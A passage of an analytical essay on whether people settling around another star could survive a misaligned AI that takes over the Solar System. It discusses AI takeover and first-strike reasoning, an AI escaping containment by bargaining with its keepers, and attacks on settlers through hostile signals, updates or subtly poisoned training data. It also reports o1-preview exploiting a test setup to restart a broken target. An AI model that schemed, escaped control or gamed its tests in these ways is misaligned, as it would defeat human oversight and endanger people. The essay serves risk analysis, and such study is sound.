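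The attacker can grow too, but it has less room to do so nearby. Once it uses all of the Sun's output, it has to spread to other stars, no faster than its ships can travel. Barlow puts the number of stars within 100 light-years at about 15,000. An AI spreading at 0.2c could reach all of them in 500 years, but settlers doubling every 20 years would grow more than 30 million times larger in that time. Delay would therefore help the settlers until they were using all of their own star's output, which would take about a thousand years at Proxima. After that, an attacker with thousands of stars would pull ahead again unless the settlers had also spread.

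A head start can be decisive even between similar opponents. When Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer simulated two civilisations that emerged at slightly different times, the older one sometimes wiped out the younger. In other runs the younger one kept a few planets because the older one's colonies had used up their attempts to expand or had no suitable planets nearby. Civilisations that started at about the same time ended up with roughly half the galaxy each.

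If the settlers gain by waiting, the attacker has a reason to strike early. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes an extreme case, a ship flying towards the Earth so close to the speed of light that its crew would see the whole history of civilisation pass in less than a year. Planets that looked harmless at departure could become threats before the crew had time to react. According to the paper, this would give the travellers a strong motive either to hide or to send out probes that destroyed potential rivals in advance. An AI that stayed at home would see the settlers grow at a normal pace, but it could also work out that they might become a threat and that it would do better to attack early.

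The argument for striking early usually assumes that nobody else is watching, but Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, considers what happens if somebody might be. In one example, an agent that wants to survive faces a rival that is certain to attack it. Over three time steps, the agent can expect to last 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen third party might punish whoever strikes or help whoever holds back. Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the agent thinks the chance of such intervention is no more than about 45 per cent. Over 200 later steps, that limit falls below 4 per cent.

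Dam's result shows only that, above the limit, some beliefs about the third party favour restraint, while others still favour striking. An AI that was confident it had no neighbours could disregard third parties, and it might have good grounds for that confidence if it had already taken over the Solar System. Settlers could try to become the unseen third party themselves by founding more than one colony and keeping some secret. Whether the threat of retaliation would deter an AI also depends on what it wants.

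### Fragile structures and unknown weapons

The most productive structures in space may be the hardest to defend. Thin collectors close to a star give the most power for their mass, and tightly packed computers run fastest. If they cannot dodge, a careful defender has to do without them and accept the lower output.

A single thin mirror can dodge quite well. In sunlight as strong as the Earth's, light pressure could move a mirror weighing ten grams per square metre 3,400 km off its path in a day. But enough mirrors to catch most of a star's light would cover nearly the whole sphere around it, so an attacker could hit some of them by firing almost anywhere. Settlers would have to choose between using most of their star's light and being able to hide, although they need the power to match their attacker.

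An attacker's giant structures are also vulnerable to small projectiles. In reply to the forum post about unclaimed resources, a reader noted that tiny pieces of debris can destroy a satellite and suggested that defenders on Earth could wreck a huge, thin space laser with a cheap projectile. The poster tended to agree but answered that a hostile AI could build its weapon farther out. A laser near the Sun is already far from settlers at Proxima. Their projectile would take nearly five years to reach it at 0.9c, and the laser could fire the whole time.

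Some weapons might destroy a star system without letting anyone capture it. The most extreme is vacuum decay. Some theories allow empty space to be stable only up to a point, so that enough energy in one place might tip it into a lower-energy state. A bubble of altered physics would then spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached and leaving settlers no warning and no defence. Nobody knows whether this is possible or whether any machine could cause it. An AI that wanted resources would have no use for such a weapon, except perhaps as a threat, because setting it off would destroy everything the AI had too.

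Millidge and Wiblin rule out faster-than-light travel and wormholes, and Millidge writes that if such things are possible, "all bets are off". Less exotic discoveries could matter too. The two galaxies they imagine have nothing left to invent, but settlers would arrive with the technology of the day they left, perhaps four centuries out of date. They could catch up by radio only if someone friendly was still transmitting from home. The forum post extends the rule about resources to science, so that defenders must also discover enough to beat any weapon built from discoveries they have not made, though nobody could ever check that they had done so.

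### The absence of visible wars

If attackers usually won, the Galaxy might show signs of it, but Barlow argues that it shows none. In an all-out war between self-replicating probes, both sides would turn all usable material into more probes. The Solar System is intact, so nobody has mined it for this purpose. Barlow also points out that the clouds of gas and dust in which new stars form still exist. Gravity holds stars and giant planets together so tightly that machines might be able to use only smaller bodies, which he estimates have a total mass of 10²² to 10²³ kg in a typical system. A star-forming cloud contains about 10³⁰ kg, most of it only loosely bound.

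Barlow writes that such clouds would be "major military prizes", yet they still exist and are still forming stars. He takes this as a sign that the Galaxy has seen neither an all-out war nor an arms race, and thinks the same is true of other galaxies. Most of a cloud is hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials, but this weakens the argument only slightly. Even if heavier elements make up only 1 per cent of a cloud, it still holds at least 100,000 times as much usable material as a typical system.

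The unmined Solar System is weaker evidence than the unmined clouds, because nobody would be here to observe it if it had been mined. But the clouds last only tens of millions of years before they turn into stars or disperse, so those visible today formed long after any war that ended a billion years ago. They are evidence against such a war only if the winners would have kept mining. Barlow also concedes that if machines cannot take apart stars and giant planets, a war in other systems might have left no damage detectable from Earth.

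The absence of any past war would not show that defenders win. One early civilisation might have spread through the whole Galaxy, which Barlow thinks would take its probes about ten million years, and kept all later ones in check. Or there may never have been anyone to fight. Barlow seems to lean towards that explanation, and if he is right, the clouds have survived because no one ever tried to take them.

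## Would a misaligned AI have reason to go after settlers?

An AI able to destroy a settlement at Proxima might have no interest in doing so if it could get everything it wanted at home. Only some of the goals a misaligned AI could have would give it a reason to cross four light-years. It might want every human dead, want the star's light and the system's rock regardless of who lived there, or worry that the settlers would one day build a machine that could beat it.

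### Hunting the last humans

People who argue about this danger often have different kinds of machines in mind. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), Rendall (2024) argued that some space settlements could survive disasters that destroyed others. He noted that Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war, presumably because they have so little to do with each other. A reader replied that an AI set on killing everyone could send an automated killer probe, which would be far easier than sending a human colony the same distance. Rendall thought this improbable. He wrote that an AI would need "a strange set of motives" to go after hermits elsewhere in the Solar System, and that the hermits might have time to prepare.

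The reader also doubted that every misaligned AI would track down tiny remnants of humanity, but pointed out that the same doubt applies on Earth, where an AI might have no reason to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean. One common answer is that the AI would turn everything it could reach into computing power, but then it would also want the material in a colony on Pluto. If an AI would ignore a colony on Pluto because it was small and harmless, it would probably ignore the Sentinelese too, and some of humanity would survive without leaving Earth.

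The analogy fails in one respect. An AI could kill the islanders without any reason to, for example by overheating the planet with its factories, but this wouldn't hurt anyone at Proxima. Distance protects settlers from the by-products of an AI's work on Earth, which may be among the more likely causes of death for people living there.

Hatred is probably the least likely motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about misaligned AI for more than two decades, put a list of claims to the economist Bryan Caplan. One of them, as Caplan (2016) quotes it, was that "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". Caplan agreed at least that AIs are not automatically nice. But training could accidentally leave a system with an aversion to people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano mentions this possibility in a long reply to an essay by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's frequent co-author: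 Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*

An AI of this kind would have as much reason to kill people at Proxima as people anywhere else. If it already controlled the Sun, it would have the resources to search for survivors for thousands of years.

### Why most goals lead to other stars

A misaligned AI could have reason to take the settlers' star even if its goal has nothing to do with the settlers. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. A system that makes paperclips and a system that proves theorems can both do more with extra energy and matter, so each has a reason to gather them even if its goal mentions neither.

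The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It applies to settlers because most of the available resources lie around other stars. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one of the book's chapters, the matter and energy that space colonisation might make available would support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to simulate 10⁵⁸ human lives. In Bostrom's view, human-level intelligence would apparently be enough for an agent to claim these resources, if it was patient, careful about existential risks and unopposed.

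Yudkowsky and Soares take the idea to the limits of physics in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page in its online supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, says the story in one chapter is their best guess about what a superintelligence could do. It might build computers powered by whole stars. It might also extract hydrogen from stars and fuse it in reactors, which would waste much less of the energy. Proxima has about an eighth of the Sun's mass, so it would be worth far more to a machine that could mine stars than its dim light suggests.

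A misaligned AI could reach settlers without hunting them. An AI that wants as many resources as possible will eventually send something to every star it can reach. It would probably start with Proxima because the nearest star is the easiest to get to, which is also why settlers would choose it. Settling a more distant star would only delay the AI's arrival. An AI spreading at 0.2c would cover 100 light-years in 500 years, only somewhat longer than a ship at 0.01c would take to reach Proxima.

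### What a nearby star is worth

Stars are a long way off, and a return that arrives in 60 years is worth less to most investors than one that arrives tomorrow. Whether the trip pays depends on how much less. Suppose a probe takes energy E to launch, the machines it builds collect energy A each year from a time T years after launch, and the AI discounts the future at a rate r per year. If the collection then goes on indefinitely, the AI gets back

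(A / E) × (1 + r)^(−T) / r

times what it spent. Proxima will go on shining for trillions of years, so "indefinitely" is close enough.

Accelerating Armstrong and Sandberg's 500-tonne replicator and its braking fuel to 0.2c would take about 10²² joules, as much energy as humanity uses in 16 years. If the replicator's descendants collected a third of Proxima's light, they would recover that energy in a twentieth of a second. In the table, they take 39 years after arrival to build the collectors, somewhat longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate for taking Mercury apart, because Proxima provides less light to power the work.

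| Yearly discount rate | Return on a probe at 0.2c | Return on a probe at 0.01c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 600 billion times | 1,600 trillion times |
| 3 per cent | 3.5 billion times | 90 million times |
| 7 per cent | 150 million times | 0.9 times |
| 10 per cent | 20 million times | 0.000002 times |

The fast probe would still break even for an AI that discounted the future at about 40 per cent a year. The slow probe needs far fewer resources to launch but takes more than four centuries to arrive, so it is worthwhile only for an agent with some patience. An AI that does not age has little reason to prefer this century to the next, except that it might lose what it owns in the meantime, and that risk would be small if it had no rivals.

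These returns leave out the resources needed to design the probe and build the launcher, and the chance that the probe fails. But even if only one fast probe in a thousand worked, the AI would get back 20,000 times what it put in at the highest of these discount rates. A more serious objection is that the energy would be at Proxima, not in the Solar System. A machine that wants paperclips and doesn't care where they are can make them there, but one that cares only about the Solar System would gain only from what came back, such as research results sent by radio or goods that took centuries to arrive.

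The AI would also have to trust any probe it sent. A probe that copies itself four light-years away could end up with different goals, and a copy that turned against the AI and had a whole star's resources would be far more dangerous to it than a thousand settlers. An AI that had not solved its own version of the alignment problem might keep all its machinery within easy reach. If it had solved that problem, it would gain so much from expanding to other stars that its failure to do so would be hard to explain.

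Even a misaligned AI that can wait centuries for its returns might have reason to start at once. Soares points out that an AI that develops slightly faster can claim slightly more galaxies before they pass out of reach.

### The price of leaving people alone

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that an AI collecting the Sun's light would leave a gap for the Earth only if it had some wish to keep the Earth alive, however little light it would lose. He is answering the common argument that space is big enough for everyone, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and an AI could collect the rest. He compares the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. The Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to about $77 of Arnault's $170 billion, but Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like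 it, though he would pay it for something he wanted.

Sparing settlers could cost an AI less than this or far more, depending on how they live. Proxima b orbits very close to its small star. If it is about as wide as the Earth, it intercepts roughly 400 times as large a share of its star's light as the Earth does of the Sun's. On Arnault's scale, sparing it would cost about $33,000, while sparing a habitat that ran on 100 megawatts would cost about three thousandths of a cent. Settlers who lived in habitats far from the star and used their own reactors would also be out of the way of anything an AI was likely to build first.

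Christiano thinks Soares and Yudkowsky give too little weight to how little an AI would lose by sparing humans. He guesses that killing everyone on Earth would raise an AI's total resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a very faint preference for or against humans would outweigh the gain. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend more than this on preserving the environment and on honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. An AI that had developed among people might also care about them a little, and Christiano considers the psychology of advanced AI too uncertain for anyone to be confident that it would not.

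Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and that a machine that cared slightly about "something kinda like humans" might well build an optimised imitation of humans instead of keeping the originals. But he could not rule out a small future for humanity, on a spare asteroid turned into a computer "or maybe even star if we're lucky". He thinks such a future matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe, though it would matter more than anything else to settlers at Proxima.

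The supplement to the 2025 book is more pessimistic. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* argues that a superintelligence would most likely consume the Earth for resources, though it does not claim complete certainty. *Resources for Chapter 5* argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. These arguments concern people who live where the AI does, so they apply to settlers at Proxima only once machines arrive there to use the star.

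Another commenter on Soares's essay roughly estimated a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people if it took over, and in that case a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. He has since said that he finds both outcomes notably less likely. His original figures imply a one-in-six chance that the AI would kill nearly everyone but leave some people alive. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for people at another star.

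### An AI that stays at home

Some goals would never take a machine beyond the Solar System. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. More ordinary goals might not require leaving either. An AI that wanted to control one country forever, or to run a particular data centre without interruption, would have no use for more stars once it judged itself secure.

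Yudkowsky doubts that such an AI would be the last one anybody built. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call this a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he thinks that training a system to solve harder problems also tends to make it more persistent. In his example, from 2024, OpenAI gave its model o1-preview a computer security exercise, but the machine it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found another fault in the test set-up and used it to restart the machine with an instruction to display the answer. Yudkowsky also thinks that an AI which ended up with many goals would probably have at least one that it could always serve a little better with more energy.

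He adds that even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work, though a careful AI might decide against it for fear of losing control of its helper. But his point about selection is hard for settlers to dismiss. Even if ninety-nine out of a hundred independent AIs stay at home, settlers still have to deal with the other one, unless the ninety-nine hold it back.

An AI that wants nothing beyond the Solar System may also find it hard to feel secure, because it still has an interest in what enters the system. If it expects to need its data centre for a million years, it has to consider what a settlement at Proxima could become in that time.

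### Fear of a rival

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would kill people not only for their atoms but also because, having just built one superintelligence, they could build another. Even if the people themselves were harmless, the second machine might not be, and he thinks killing them would be easier than making everything the AI owned safe against whatever they built next. He also expects that killing them would be easier than watching them, because they would keep looking for ways around the surveillance.

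Christiano disagrees about the resources required. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter argued that giving each person several superintelligent guards would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive, since the guards would be copies of systems the AI already used everywhere else.

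Their reply works better on Earth than at Proxima, because an AI at home cannot guard people four light-years away. Suppose the settlers build a rival superintelligence whose industry doubles every year. The AI at home sees the first signs 4.24 years later and launches projectiles at 0.9c the same day. By the time they arrive, the rival's industry is about 500 times as large as it was when those signs appeared. If the AI at home can only send machines at 0.2c, the factor is about 45 million.

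An AI that feared a rival would not wait for signs of one. It could strike while the settlement was still small, or send guards ahead of the ship to meet the settlers on arrival. Sending guards would take few more resources than sending a projectile, because the machine sent to claim the star could also guard the settlers, who might then live under supervision for as long as the AI chose. Stopping the ship from leaving would take the fewest resources. An AI already in control of the Solar System would be unlikely to let a thousand people with computers go to another star unless it had decided that they did not matter or had arranged to deal with them later. Settlers who got away safely would most likely have left before the AI took over.

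How much an AI fears a new rival depends partly on how many it already has. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the same online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they cannot tell whether one AI would dominate or several would share power. If there were several, they might agree to respect one another's property but not people's. One AI would not distrust another for taking a planet from humans, just as nobody thinks a man is a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds to check that a promise was honest. Settlers could not offer such a guarantee, and an AI four light-years away would have no quick way to check that they had kept a promise to build nothing dangerous.

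Competition between AIs could increase the danger to settlers. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A society gains almost nothing by developing a few days faster, but one AI racing others can gain a much larger share of the total resources. Rival AIs near the Sun might each want to reach Proxima first to keep it from the others.

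### The dark forest

A more general argument for striking first comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, which compares civilisations to hunters in a forest who shoot any other living thing they find. The premises are that nobody can be sure of a stranger's intentions across interstellar distances and that a weak stranger may become strong after a sudden leap in technology, so waiting to find out could be fatal.

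The economist Wim Naudé uses the argument to warn about machines that humans did not build. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) reasons that civilisations elsewhere may have had hundreds of millions of years to develop AI, so any advanced aliens people meet will probably be superintelligent machines. He borrows a simple game from earlier work, in which hidden aliens live at Proxima. They detect a signal from Earth and can strike or do nothing. If they do nothing, humanity later gets the same choice. Whoever strikes destroys the other and gains from removing a threat. Humanity would therefore strike if it got the chance, and the aliens know this, so they strike first.

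The result follows directly from the payoffs. Striking always works in this game, costs nothing and never provokes a response. A slightly fuller version shows what Naudé's game leaves out. Let g be what the attacker gains by removing the victim, q the chance that the victim would otherwise attack one day, p the chance that somebody hits back after a first strike, and L what the attacker would lose if it was hit. If being hit costs the same in either case, striking pays when

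g + qL > pL

In Naudé's game p is zero, so any gain gives the attacker reason to strike first. If p is larger than q, a first strike makes the attacker less safe and is worthwhile only if the gain g outweighs the extra risk.

Naudé adds a second reason to expect trouble, which he calls the galactic colonisation imperative. Any planet's resources are finite, natural selection may favour civilisations that expand, and a peaceful civilisation might expand to stop a hostile one from doing so first. An AI from the Solar System would have the same reason to occupy Proxima, even if it had nothing against the people there and no immediate use for the star.

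He is more doubtful than his title suggests. Both arguments may be based on human habits that minds not shaped by evolution need not share, and he cites the suggestion that superintelligences might prefer to cooperate or avoid one another. They might also explore by remote sensing and make whatever they need where they are, without travelling.

Liu's dark forest applies only partly to an AI and the settlers who flee it. His hunters survive by staying silent, but silence would not hide the settlers, because the AI saw them leave and knows where they went. His premise about leaps in technology does fit very well. Soares describes the same fear, and an AI that had itself gone from nothing to superintelligence within a few decades would know that such leaps can happen.

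### Can settlers deter an attack?

Janne Korhonen argued against first strikes ten years before Naudé's paper. In *MAD with aliens?* (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction), Korhonen (2013) drew on the history of nuclear deterrence to ask whether aliens would destroy humanity merely because it might threaten them one day. He assumed that civilisations weigh risks against benefits, that technology eventually runs into practical limits, and that no attack or defence is certain to succeed. He also assumed that nobody can travel faster than light or easily prove peaceful intentions from a distance, and that a civilisation with no retaliation to fear has little need to destroy anyone.

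His table of outcomes supports the last assumption.

| | The victim can never be a threat | The victim could become a threat |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker strikes | No gain in security | The victim may retaliate |
| The attacker holds back | No gain in security, and the two may cooperate | The victim may attack or cooperate |

Attacking a harmless victim achieves nothing, and attacking a dangerous one is risky. To escape punishment, the attacker has to find every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to respond, and face no third party willing to intervene. Korhonen calculates the chance of punishment by multiplying the probabilities of these four conditions and subtracting the result from one. An attacker that is 95 per cent sure of each condition still faces an 18.5 per cent chance of punishment, which rises to 34 per cent if it is only 90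 per cent sure of each.

He thinks this would deter most civilisations. He takes from a study of nuclear forces the idea that being able to destroy ten cities is enough to deter the United States or Russia. Even the ten largest American cities hold less than 8 per cent of the country's population, so a credible threat may need to put at risk only between a hundredth and a tenth of what the attacker has.

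Survivors who might retaliate are a large part of Korhonen's case, and some could be living in habitats far from their star. He writes that a population of 5,000 survivors growing by 1 per cent a year could reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. Growth at 1 per cent would take about 1,400 years to reach that number, and 700 years would require 2 per cent. Both periods are short for an attacker that wants to be safe for millions of years.

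Witnesses also matter, like the third parties in Dam's example, because they might strike the attacker before it struck them. Korhonen thinks they would most likely be related to the victim or the attacker, for example as colonies. He says his arguments also apply between a colony and its home world, which is close to the case of settlers and an AI at the Sun.

### When the attacker is an AI and the victim is new

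Several of Korhonen's assumptions apply to a superintelligence at least as well as they apply to aliens. It would certainly weigh risks against benefits, and the speed of light would limit it too. But his claim that a secure civilisation has no need to destroy others depends on that civilisation already having enough. He argues that anyone who can travel between stars can recycle almost everything on board, and will find it easier to live the same way at home than to raid other people's planets. An AI that always had a use for more energy would never have enough. Korhonen considers civilisations that strip whole star systems, but he doubts that this galaxy contains any, because nobody has seen their traces. The absence of traces is little evidence about a machine that people have yet to build.

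He also expects trade, since comparative advantage should let even very unequal civilisations gain from it. Yudkowsky rejects this argument. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from exchange if both go on existing, but not that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking what the weaker one has. Once cars could do their work, some horses were no longer worth feeding. Settlers could trade for their safety only if their work was worth more to the AI than the resources they used, although a small habitat would use few resources.

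The four probabilities look much better for the attacker than in Korhonen's examples. His aliens would typically be 200 light-years apart, so an attacker's information about its victim would be at least 400 years old when the attack arrived. At Proxima, it would be nine years old for a projectile at 0.9c. The AI would also know who the settlers were, what they took with them and roughly how fast they could build. If it were 99 per cent sure of each condition, the chance of punishment would be 4 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it would be 0.4 per cent. In the inequality for striking first, p would then be so low that even a slight fear of the settlers would justify an attack.

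A young settlement could hardly punish anyone. If it used 100 megawatts and had a perfect launcher, it would need almost 600 years of its entire output to launch one tonne toward the Sun at 0.2c. Once it used as much power as humanity does now, it would need about 26 hours. A single fast probe could devastate the home planet of the aliens Korhonen had in mind, but one hit would matter less to an AI with a widely spread swarm of collectors and copies of itself in many places. To threaten even a hundredth of what the AI owned, the settlers would need an industry not much smaller than the AI's.

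Korhonen compares aliens who might be listening to humanity's signals with the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not. Some American planners wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared, and as late as 1954 an advisory group proposed provoking a war before the Soviet arsenal became too dangerous. No president agreed, partly because of moral objections and political difficulties, but also because the available forces were unreliable and, after 1949, because some Soviet bombs would almost certainly get through in retaliation. An AI facing a new settlement would be in a similar position, probably with more reliable weapons and without voters or allies to restrain it. The settlers would be in the greatest danger just after they arrived.

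The settlers' best hope of deterrence may be Korhonen's witnesses. If there are ten settlements at ten different stars and the AI has a 95 per cent chance of wiping out each one, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. Its people would know what had happened and would have good reason to prepare. The AI could attack all ten at once, timing the launches so that no settlement saw another destroyed before it was attacked itself. But it would have to find them all, including any that their founders had kept secret.

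## Could a hostile AI reach settlers by signal or travel with them?

Toby Ord argues in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that spreading over many planets would do little against some of the worst dangers. Disease, war and tyranny on one world would make them somewhat more likely on others. Ord puts misaligned AI and vacuum decay in a smaller group of risks that are almost completely correlated, meaning that "if they affect one planet, they will likely affect all".

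The more correlated the settlements' risks of failure are, the less protection an extra settlement gives. Suppose there are ten settlements, each with a one-in-two chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand. If a single cause destroys either all of them or none, that chance is one in two, and humanity is no safer with ten settlements than with one.

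Most cases lie somewhere between. Let s be the chance of a cause that destroys every settlement at once, and q the chance that a settlement fails on its own if that cause never strikes. With n settlements, the chance that all of them fail is

s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

Adding settlements reduces the chance that they all fail separately, but not the chance that a shared cause makes them all fail. If each settlement has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and 10 percentage points of that come from a shared cause, the chance that all of them fail is about 10 per cent whether there are ten settlements or a thousand.

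A hostile AI with fast ships or projectiles could be such a shared cause. But an AI is also a program, so it can cross space as a signal or travel in the computers of the settlers' ship. Settlers can also write a new one themselves.

### A message that outruns every ship

A signal reaches Proxima in 4.24 years, while a ship at 0.01c takes 424. An AI that took over the Solar System 419 years after the ship left could still get a message to Proxima before the settlers arrived. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a forum post, argues that a misaligned AI from Earth would spread fastest by sending signals that led listeners to download and run it.

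Transmitting a program takes little energy. A one-megawatt infrared laser, about as powerful as the best long-running lasers today, could send about half a megabit per second if each side had a 10-metre telescope, assuming ten photons per bit and ignoring glare from the Sun. Sending a terabyte, enough for an AI model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, would take about six months. Launching Armstrong and Sandberg's 500-tonne replicator at 0.2c, with the fuel it needs to brake, would take about 600 million times as much energy as that transmission.

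A hostile signal does nothing until a machine decodes it. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, list what a hostile alien transmission would need: a beacon to attract attention, a language lesson in pictures, bait such as advanced technology, a blueprint for a simple computer, and a program to run on it. The program would be an AI that learned quickly while keeping its goals. They think people would have to install the AI, because it could not infect the internet directly. They also think a civilisation is vulnerable only between building its first computers and having advanced AI of its own.

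An AI from home could attack settlers by signal much more easily than aliens could. It would know the settlers' languages and might well have the plans of their computers and a copy of their software. It could search that copy for a bug in the program that handles incoming messages, and a signal that exploited the bug might take over the receiver without anyone agreeing to install anything. The settlers would also be expecting messages from home, and a false one could look exactly like a genuine one.

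If the software had no usable flaw, the AI would have to work through people. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) describes a message that leads its readers to build a dangerous device that looks harmless. Even well-meant information about alien biology could do harm if someone used it to create a disease. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, a post on the EA Forum, lists "memetic hazards", dangerous ideas that spread from person to person, among the threats to a civilisation living around many stars. An AI could therefore send a religion or a political cause instead of a program.

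Distance makes persuasion harder. Each exchange would take eight and a half years, so the AI could have only about a dozen with the settlers in a century. It could send prepared arguments for every reaction it expected, but it could not adjust to the person it was talking to until a copy of it was running in the settlement.

### Can anyone make a message safe?

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, asked whether people could screen an alien message for danger. A simple picture is fairly safe because people can print it and study it on paper, where only its meaning can hurt them. Longer technical messages require a computer, because the sender would probably compress them and nobody can carry out billions of decompression steps by hand. Even TeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for formulas, can express any computation,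 so a page of equations written in it is also a program.

Earlier writers had suggested running such messages on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned imagine a strict version, a computer on the Moon with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The message contains an AI that offers to act as a galactic library. Its keepers have to talk to it, or there would be no point in running it. It offers a cure for cancer in return for 10 per cent more computing power, and once they accept, they have no clear point at which to stop trading. The cure might be a design for microscopic robots that nobody understands. The AI might also offer to save a guard's dying daughter. If news of it leaked, a movement might form to set it free. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the chance of escape in any period is above zero, the AI will get out eventually.

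That conclusion fails if the chance of escape falls quickly enough. An AI with a 1 per cent chance of escaping each year has a 63 per cent chance of getting out within a century. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves each year as its keepers learn, the AI has about a 98 per cent chance of never getting out. The keepers could also switch it off. But Hippke and Learned are right that the keepers could not be certain beforehand that a complex message was safe, because no general procedure can work out what every possible program will do.

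Hippke and Learned nevertheless "strongly encourage" people to read an alien message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. They suggest that friendly senders may be much more common than malicious ones. Settlers who had fled a misaligned AI would have good reason to expect that a message from home was more likely to be malicious than friendly.

Settlers would also have to take threats seriously. Hippke and Learned mention a message announcing that the sender will blow up the Sun tomorrow, which might cause panic even if false. An AI that controlled the Sun's output could truthfully threaten to burn the settlers' planet unless they ran its program.

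Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, would rather handle a message carefully than leave it unread. He cites an earlier suggestion that aliens might send something like a large language model, which would be valuable but unpredictable once someone ran it. He worries most about competition on Earth. Large companies have the computers, and in some cases the antennas, to pursue a signal on their own, and no obligation to tell anyone what they find. Other researchers he cites argue that no state could easily monopolise communication with aliens, and if they are right, no state could easily prevent others from communicating with them.

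A rehearsal called A Sign in Space, in which organisers released a mock alien message, suggests how people would react. According to Garrett, a community of thousands extracted the signal within days, but decoding the picture in it took another year. A sender wanting quick results could make decoding easier. A reader commenting on *Could a single alien message destroy us* describes a message that begins with the first 50 prime numbers and a short program that finds them. A few more examples teach the programming language, and the message then provides an AI written in it. The reader expects dozens of people to have the AI running within 12 hours of publication.

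A ship with a thousand people and one large antenna could control what it receives much more easily than Earth could. But a settlement that grew to millions, with telescopes in many places, would lose this advantage. Censors also could not simply scan incoming data for programs because, as Garrett points out, compressed or encrypted data can look just like noise.

### An AI already on board

Even if settlers destroyed every message they received, a hostile AI could still travel with them in the ship's own computers. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) lists the jobs that AI would have to do on a distant craft, such as correcting the course, finding faults, and making repairs and upgrades. More advanced systems might build a habitat before people arrive and teach the settlers' children. In some proposals, AI would raise the first settlers from embryos.

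A crew could hardly run a very large interstellar ship without automation. According to *World ships*, several components would need repair or replacement every second. At three per second, a ship carrying 10,000 people would need about 260,000 repairs or replacements a day, or 26 per person. Dynamic Business reports that the designers of Chrysalis, the winning entry in the Project Hyperion contest, would also involve AI in government and in passing knowledge from one generation to the next. An AI with all these jobs would control the air, the records and much of what children learned about why their ancestors had left.

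The builders might try to limit the danger by installing only simple systems. Hein and Baxter use a measure that shows what they would give up:

Π = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(μ, g)

V is a system's expected success at achieving a goal g in an environment μ. The weights ν and γ reflect which environments and goals matter, and the sum runs over all of them. Hein and Baxter argue that a simple exploring craft trained on data from the Solar System would score close to zero in surroundings unlike its training data. A more general AI that could make its own plans would therefore make a ship safer from accidents, but would be harder for its builders to check. The measure also does not cover goals that the makers did not choose, which a misaligned system might pursue very well.

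A hostile AI on board would not have to catch the ship, aim or brake, but it might have good reason to behave well until the ship arrived. During the voyage it would have only the ship's power and materials, and it might need the crew for repairs. After arrival, the AI would have a planetary system to build with. Four centuries of travel without trouble would therefore be weak evidence that it was safe.

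If ten ships carried copies of the same AI, they would share any hidden flaw it had, and sending them to different stars would not make their failures independent. The founders could give each ship an AI from a different developer, but developers often use similar methods and data, so some shared risk would remain.

Updates from home could repair such flaws or introduce them. If engineers at home found a dangerous fault ten years after a 0.01c ship left, the ship would be a tenth of a light-year away, and a correction would reach it in about five weeks. A hostile AI that had taken over at home in the meantime could send a harmful update by the same channel. A digital signature shows only that the sender has the right key, which such an AI would probably have. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* lists computer viruses among the many failures that could each end such a voyage.

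New training data might be a subtler danger than new software. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told one language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes became fond of cats as well. An AI at home might hide a trait this way in data that looked harmless to the settlers. But the paper traces the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model, so the settlers might avoid it by training in another way.

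### An AI the settlers build themselves

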